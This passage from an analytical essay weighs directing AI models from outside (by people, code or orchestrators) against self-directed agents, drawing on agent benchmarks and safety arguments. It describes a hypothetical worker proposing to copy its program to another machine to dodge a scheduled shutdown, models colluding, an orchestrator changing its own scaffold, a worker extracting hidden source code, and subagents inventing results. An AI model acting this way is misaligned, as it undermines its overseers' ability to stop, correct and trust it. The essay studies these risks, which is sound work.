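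The standard reply is that twenty systems far cleverer than people, all better off cooperating, would probably find a way to cooperate that their designers hadn't thought of. Drexler considers this too vague to rule out a specific design, and says that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. That is a lot to ask, but anyone making the objection should still explain how the systems would find each other and agree. The objection is stronger when there are only two players, as in debate. OpenAI's agents also pursued a shared aim although they were supposed to work separately, which shows that intending systems to work separately isn't enough to keep them from cooperating.

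Collusion between models matters for safety, but outcome-seeking can move from the individual models to the whole system without it. If three models compete to explain the fall in yield and three others attack their explanations, all six may be honest rivals, yet their rivalry makes the whole system better at producing whatever the final chooser selects.

### Organisations that defend their goals

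Drexler takes human institutions as his model. Organisations with divided roles have sent spacecraft to the Moon, although no single person understood everything involved. He argues that correcting the course of a system organised this way isn't especially difficult, because its plans include procedures for revising them.

Critics answer that organisations also defend their goals. Companies, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies have many parts and can still be very hard to redirect. An organisation may have a procedure for changing course and never use it.

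People also disagree about what we can learn from companies. Some cite them as systems that pursue goals for years while most of the staff think no further than the current job. Others reply that the staff want to satisfy their managers, who want to satisfy their own managers, so the goal is present at every level.

This second description helps explain why organisations resist change. The head of a department defends its budget because her job and her colleagues' jobs depend on it. A worker model that answers one question has no such stake unless training has given it one. The comparison fits an orchestrator rewarded for results better. It applies directly to the people around an AI system, who may have good reasons of their own to keep a failing inquiry going.

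### Block the route and see who finds another

Soares's definition can help locate the outcome-seeking in a particular system. An investigator would specify the result beforehand, wait until the system had settled on a route to it, and then block that route while leaving others open. She would note which part produced the new route and which part made the system take it, then repeat the test with different obstacles in case the first detour was luck. This test applies Soares's definition, but he did not propose it. The results in the table are expectations based on how each loop works, not measurements.

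| External loop | Obstacle | Who finds another route | Who makes the system take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The supplier withholds its data | The engineer, or the worker if she asks | The engineer |
| The plant's forty-call program | The records rule out every cause on the list | The worker, in a new call | The code, by asking for more causes |
| The Tower of Hanoi decomposition | The smallest disk is stuck to its peg | Nobody | Nobody |
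| A trained orchestrator | A subagent reports that the humidity log is missing | The orchestrator | The orchestrator |

The plant's program can get past only the kinds of obstacles its author foresaw. If someone moved the batch records to another server, the comparison would fail and the program would stop with an error message. A trained orchestrator might send a subagent to look for the records. The Tower of Hanoi system would go on printing moves. A decomposition is more persistent if people or models split the questions as they go. An assistant who can't answer a question tells whoever asked it, who then has to find another question.

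Sometimes the worker gets around the obstacle before any report of it reaches the loop, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the hidden source code. In that case the outcome-seeking is at least partly in the worker, however carefully the loop was written.

Comparing runs with the route open and blocked would also help separate persistence from ability. Suppose a system with a reward-trained orchestrator finds the cause in 18 of 20 runs when the route is open and 15 of 20 when it is blocked. With a copy of the orchestrator from before reward training, the system succeeds in 17 of 20 open runs but only 4 of 20 blocked ones. The earlier copy can do the work but seldom recovers from a setback, so the reward training probably produced the persistence. If the earlier copy had instead done worse by the same amount in both conditions, lower general ability would be the more likely explanation.

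### What changes when the goal moves

A reviewer of Soares's post lists three ways in which a system might avoid the danger he describes. The system could want to act with integrity more than it wants the result. Developers could build its persistence so that it never extends to turning against people. Or people could avoid building AI that carries out long tasks on its own, for instance by keeping humans in the loop. Direction from outside keeps humans in the loop only while a person makes the decisions. Once a program or another model takes over, safety depends on which part of the system holds the goal and what people can do about it.

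| What holds the goal | Can people read it? | Can they edit it? | What limits it? | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | They can ask her | By persuading her | Her time and authority | Yes, though she may object |
| A hand-written program | Yes, in the code and the prompts | Yes, a line at a time | Limits on calls, time and tools | Yes, by ending the process |
| A fixed decomposition | Yes, in the plan | Yes, before the run | The list of steps | Yes, by sending no more steps |
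| A trained orchestrator | Its prompt and briefs, but not its weights | Partly by prompt, otherwise by retraining | Limits in the scaffold | Yes, if it can't interfere with the scaffold |

Both the plant's program and a reward-trained orchestrator seek outcomes by Soares's definition, but direction by code has a large practical advantage. The engineer can quickly find and correct a wrong target in the program, whereas she may not know that a reward-trained orchestrator has learned the wrong target.

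A person who directs the model is harder to inspect and modify than a program, and she understands her overseers well. People still accept her in this role because they have long experience with human motives, and because she works slowly and answers to an employer.

A system can resist a shutdown, as Soares fears, only if some part of it recognises the shutdown as an obstacle. A line of code that counts calls can't do this, but the worker can. Suppose the plant's program sends the worker the same question after every setback, "What stands in the way of finding the cause, and how could we get round it?", and carries out the answer automatically. Suppose also that the notes in the prompt include an email from the engineer saying she will end the run on Friday. An undriven worker could correctly list the email as an obstacle and suggest copying the program to another machine. The system would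 then be resisting its overseer, even though the worker had only answered a question and the code had run as usual.

Three ordinary precautions would prevent this: narrowing the questions the program sends to the model, accepting only actions from a fixed list, and keeping information about the program's supervision out of the prompts. A reviewer can confirm all three by reading the code.

A trained orchestrator is harder to protect against. Its job is to ask open questions, it reads the reports itself, and its training has made it persistent. The scaffold can still restrict its tools and end the run, but these limits work only if the orchestrator can't change the scaffold. An orchestrator that writes and runs code may be able to.

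## What outside direction costs in capability

Precautions such as narrowing the plant program's questions make the program safer, but they also leave it fewer ways to find the fault. If outside direction always greatly weakened an inquiry, people would avoid using it on the hard problems it was meant for.

### Why choosing should help

The essayist Gwern Branwen expects outside direction to make a system much less capable. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* he argues that a system that can act will also think better, because thinking involves many choices, such as which part of the input to study, how long to work on it, which example to learn from, and which experiment to run next. Most data points teach a system little because it could already have predicted them, but a system that chooses its own data can select the informative ones.

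Suppose boards fail above some oven temperature, and the plant wants to know which of 1,024 possible limits is the true one. If the engineer has to choose all her tests in advance, she needs 1,023. If she can choose each test after seeing the last result, she needs only ten, because she can test the middle of the remaining range each time and rule out half of it. Branwen cites a general result of this kind for a simple learning problem. The number of examples needed to reach an error rate *ε* grows in proportion to 1/*ε* when they arrive at random, but only in proportion to log(1/*ε*) when the learner picks them.

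However, a few lines of code can search by repeatedly halving a range. This saves tests because each one depends on the last result, and a program can choose tests that way as well as a model can. Branwen's statistical examples are therefore much stronger evidence against plans fixed in advance than against an external loop that uses each answer to choose the next question. Such a loop is at a disadvantage when nobody can write down a good rule for choosing, or when whoever chooses knows less than the worker. Several of the choices on Branwen's list, such as which part of a text to concentrate on, also happen within a single model call, so a worker directed from outside still makes them.

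Branwen also offers a proof he calls trivial. An agent can always decline to act and merely answer, which makes it a tool, so the best agent can never be worse than the best tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. These conditions are demanding. An extra option helps only if the system uses it selectively. In tests by Su and colleagues, GPT-5 did worse when it could call other models, although it was free to ignore them.

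Some critics answer that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge, fixed body of data, and that the part that directs it can be a thin layer on top. Branwen's example of AlphaGo suggests otherwise. Training on human games made it as good as a professional, and playing against itself then made it better than any human. But that gain came from acting during training, so a developer can train a worker that way and then use it only for single answers. The risk is that the worker has learned to be persistent.

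In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses *agentic planning* to mean making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. He thinks this is most useful for complicated, unfamiliar tasks that allow little trial and error, such as running a scientific experiment or bringing a product to market. It could help even a system that only answers questions, since the system would have to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

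But he warns that people have often been wrong when they inferred what machines need from how humans do things. In 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though someone might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. He also describes how a company might automate its chief executive's planning with separate systems. One proposes plans, another forecasts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. Together these systems plan, although none of them needs to be trying to raise earnings. On this account something has to do the planning, but it need not be the model that does the work. Whether separating the two makes the results worse is an empirical question.

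### One agent or a team on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single self-directed agent with four team designs. In the *centralised* design, an orchestrator directs several agents. In the *independent* design, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. The other two designs let agents debate, either as equals or under an orchestrator.

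They tested these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations after one model was withdrawn partway through. Every design had the same tools and the same limit on total iterations, so each member of a team got fewer iterations than an agent working alone. Anthropic's test of its research system had no such control.

| Task | Solved by one agent | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
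|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent. An orchestrator raised the share of financial tasks solved from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. These tasks are easy to divide among agents. To judge a merger, for example, one agent can read the regulatory news while another goes through the company's filings and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and tended to run out of turns before it had searched widely enough.

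The Minecraft tasks are short chains in which each step depends on the one before. To make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. The orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, had another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and left the crafting to a third. Messaging one another used up effort the agents needed for reasoning. On these tasks, all four team designs did 39 to 70 per cent worse than the single agent.

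Kim and colleagues also found that teams bring less benefit when a single agent is already good at a task. Using a statistical model, they estimate that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent's success rate exceeds about 45 per cent. Some of their results don't fit this pattern. On office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9 per cent, and agents that debated as equals did better. On command-line work, a single agent solved only 34.4 per cent of tasks, but a team with an orchestrator did considerably worse. How well a task can be divided seems to matter more than how hard it is.

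The model picked the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations that the researchers had held back, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. But those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would do on a new kind of work. The figures for software repair are also less precise than they look, because each combination covered only 20 problems. Across eight models, the difference between the single agent and the best team is about two problems in 160.

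A bigger limitation here is that a model makes the decisions in all five designs. The orchestrated team separates the directing model from the models that do the work, but its members are still small agents that choose their own steps. So the study measures the capability lost by separating direction from work, not the capability lost when a person or a program directs the model. In Minecraft, the separation substantially reduced performance because the crafting agent could already see everything it needed, so the orchestrator had nothing to add.

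Large teams also become less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that as agents joined an application-development team, the number of tokens each agent used fell until the team had around eight, then rose. Token use doesn't show whether a team of eight writes the best software.

### A fixed procedure against a free agent

Software repair allows a more direct comparison between a program and a self-directed agent. The usual test, SWE-bench, consists of real problems from open-source projects, and a repair counts if the project's tests then pass. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed procedure in which code determines each step. The code prompts the model to narrow the fault down from files to functions to lines, collects several possible repairs, runs tests on them and chooses one by vote. Using GPT-4o, the procedure repaired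 96 of the 300 problems in the SWE-bench Lite set, or 32 per cent, which was more than any open-source agent had, at about 70 cents a problem.

By the end of 2024 the two approaches performed about equally well. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked, Agentless solved 50.8 per cent and a simple agent from Anthropic solved 49 per cent, according to the benchmark's public leaderboard. Both used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

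Models have since become much better at navigating a project on their own. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave 55 of the Lite problems to a minimal agent that chooses its own commands. Running on recent Claude models, it solved about 64 per cent on average. In some runs the agent was told which tests still failed, but Agentless never had this information, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

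The same paper cites more direct evidence from an experiment by Xue and Yang (2026), who let a model design its own process for improving its work as it went along. With a strong model, this worked better than pipelines whose stages were fixed in advance, but with a middling model it worked worse. As in the history of Agentless, a fixed procedure makes up for a model's poor judgement but hinders the model once its judgement is good.

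SWE-bench can no longer settle the matter. OpenAI audited the Verified set in February 2026 and concluded that it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of 138 problems that models often failed, OpenAI also found that at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82 of the full set of 500, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that remembers the original repair can pass such a test, while one that works out a different, equally good repair fails it. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September 2026. Comparisons between older and newer systems now mean rather little, though the near-tie of 2024 is less affected because both systems used the same model on the same problems.

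### A gap of 37 points from the same model

The software around a model, called a harness, can greatly change the model's score without changing who directs the work. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which a system has to find out for itself what to do. People can solve all of these environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 per cent with one that uses features designed by OpenAI.

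Those features concern *context management*, or deciding what earlier material to keep in front of the model when a long session no longer fits in its prompt. A model that has lost its notes on what a button does must press it again to find out. The model chose its own moves with both harnesses, so the gap shows how much depends on what the model can still see. It doesn't show whether a person or a program would have chosen better moves.

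Limited prompt space also complicates comparisons that do claim to measure the effect of direction. An orchestrator gives each worker a fresh prompt, so a team may beat a single agent only because the single agent's prompt filled up. Moonshot's swarm got much of its lead that way. A fair test would give the single agent equally good notes.

### Six days of self-direction

All these tests have answers that a computer can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Princeton's Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how agents do when success is less clearly defined. They took the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public, gave it to an agent, and had people who had written the paper review the agent's write-up. The agents could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

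One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data has drifted from its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credit for experiments and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on drifting data a 1. They objected that the agents had chosen data and experiments for no good reason, that the conclusions didn't follow, and that the writing was so dense it hid what the agents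 had done.

Most of the problems were in the control decisions. The agents chose their first questions well, and the reviewers recognised some of their own early ideas among them. But the agents then dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned to explore three methods for 42 hours, but it settled on one after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. Instead of starting again with the 110 hours it had left, it argued that no detector of the required kind could exist and wrote that up as its result. One reviewer called this inference "a huge leap". Good researchers sometimes have to restate a problem, but this agent restated it as one it could answer with the failures it already had.

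The agents also received plenty of criticism. AI reviewers read their drafts repeatedly. The agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each spent less than half of its budget for model calls.

Kirgis and colleagues had handed some of these decisions to rules outside the model, with little success. They required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing, but let a subagent waive the requirement if it judged the exploration sufficient. They also repeated the study of drifting data with GPT-5.6 Sol, this time running the agent inside a loop of ordinary code. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, the loop had another copy of the model review the paper and sent the agent back to work. This kept the agent from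 stopping early, but the agent still decided how to divide its effort. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. The original authors had months and the agents had only days, but the agents left so much unused that more time would probably not have helped. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

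The study shows that self-direction was a weak point of capable models in the summer of 2026. The agents chose directions badly, so a good researcher who made those choices for them might well improve the result in this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this. Testing it would require a third run in which one of the original authors read the agent's results each evening and chose what it did the next day.

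### What picking the best answer can add

An external loop often does something simpler than choosing questions. It puts the same question to several workers and keeps the best answer. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove a limit on what this can achieve. Suppose all the workers use the same frozen model, with weights *W*, and worker *i* has its own scaffold *C*ᵢ of prompts and tools. Score every possible answer between 0 and 1, and write *V*\*(*W*, *C*ᵢ) for the best score that worker *i* can reach. Then the best score that selection can reach is

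*V*\*(selection) = maxᵢ *V*\*(*W*, *C*ᵢ)

Picking the best answer gets the loop as far as its best worker could go, but no further. If the plant's three workers can devise repairs that raise the yield to at most 93, 94 and 95 per cent, choosing among their repairs gives 95. Selection still saves time, because the loop can build on the best suggestion in every round.

The proof assumes that something can recognise the best answer, and that the loop chooses among complete answers. The limit also applies to each task separately. If one worker can diagnose oven faults and another can diagnose tester faults, a loop that picks correctly each time will diagnose more faults overall than either worker, but it still won't diagnose a fault that neither worker can.

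When there is no way to identify the best answer, a loop can take a majority vote instead. A vote gets every task right only if fewer than half of the workers fail on each one. For example, if three workers attempt three tasks and each fails on a different one, every worker scores two out of three and the vote scores three. In practice, workers built on similar models tend to fail on the same tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 runs of their coding agent on the 55 problems and found 23 that a majority of the runs failed. All the runs used Claude models with similar prompts, so a vote among models from different companies might do better.

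Loops that combine answers escape the limit, as Cognizant's did when it solved the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. A loop can also change what its workers can do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script for testing its repairs separately and reuses it in later rounds, which lets it attempt repairs it couldn't check before. They assume that a frozen model still sets a final ceiling, however good its scaffold. They have proposed, but not run, an experiment to measure how far a scaffold can raise results below that ceiling. It would hold the model fixed, add tools one at a time, and count how many tasks the model solves at least once in many tries.

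### Which work pays the price

How much outside direction reduces capability seems to depend mainly on how much of what the worker has just seen is needed for the next decision, and how easily that information can reach whoever makes it. The reduction varies between parts of the plant's inquiry.

Comparing the failure rates of 40 board designs suits an external loop well because the comparisons are independent. A program can assign them all at once, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the rest. Outside direction also helps when the work follows a known procedure, or when a good automatic score can guide a search. Having a second model check results helps too. In the research runs of Kirgis and colleagues, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the orchestrator, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught all five.

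A single agent and an orchestrated team differ only slightly in performance on office tasks and software repair. This suggests that separating direction from execution would reduce capability very little for much routine work, though teams need more tokens to reach the same performance.

Outside direction reduces capability most in work like tracing a fault in the tester's software. The engineer or agent reads a line of code, notices an odd value, follows it to another file and finds that the cause lies elsewhere. Each decision depends on details that were unimportant a minute earlier. If somebody else makes the decisions, the worker has to report those details without knowing which ones matter, and a summary will often leave out the important one. The director could ask to see everything, but would then repeat most of the worker's reading. A human director also adds delay.

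Letting a person choose what to investigate takes little time, because the choice comes up rarely and the facts it needs fit on a page. The choice also depends on what people want, and the two rejected papers suggest that leaving it to a person may give a better result. The same goes for deciding to abandon a line of research. People who want to keep some direction of an inquiry outside the model lose much less capability by making these two decisions themselves than by choosing which file the model opens next.

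### What competition does to a costly arrangement

Businesses consider more than safety when deciding whether to direct a model from outside. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are making their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Branwen explains this demand with the example of a driver, who wants to be at her destination rather than to be given directions. He admits that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to more agentic models, but expects the pressure for it to remain.

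His account of chess shows how the value of a human director can change. In *advanced chess*, people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters could win by choosing well among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, decided more and more games, and people limited themselves to preparing openings in advance. At each stage, people kept the decisions they could still improve, and there were fewer of these each time. Research lacks the fixed rules and clear results of chess, so it may not go the same way, or may take much longer.

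A company under this kind of pressure is more likely to loosen outside direction gradually than to abandon it all at once. It can let the model take longer steps, skim the model's reports, or have the model draft the plan that a person approves. Each change saves a little time and leaves the organisation chart the same. Developers face a similar choice in training, where a method like MONA gives up some measured reward for safety, and competitors don't have to do the same.

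The pressure to give up outside direction is greatest where speed decides who wins. Some of Drexler's critics argue that in a conflict, a group of AI services passing decisions between them will react more slowly than a single agent that sees the whole situation. They say somebody will build such agents, so the defenders will need trustworthy ones that are just as fast. Others argue that armies and factories buy equipment they can test, and that a system which keeps changing itself is no longer the one that passed the test. That argument holds for a machine tool with a ten-year service contract but is less convincing for an army that expects to lose.

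Companies can more easily accept limits on their AI systems when their competitors face the same limits. If a regulator required a person to approve every plan before an AI system altered a production line, plants that obeyed would not lose orders to domestic competitors, though they might lose some to plants abroad. How well the rule lasted would depend on how much companies could gain by breaking it. Few managers would risk a fine to save three hours on a yield problem, but a company that could release a new drug a year sooner would have a strong reason to break the rule.
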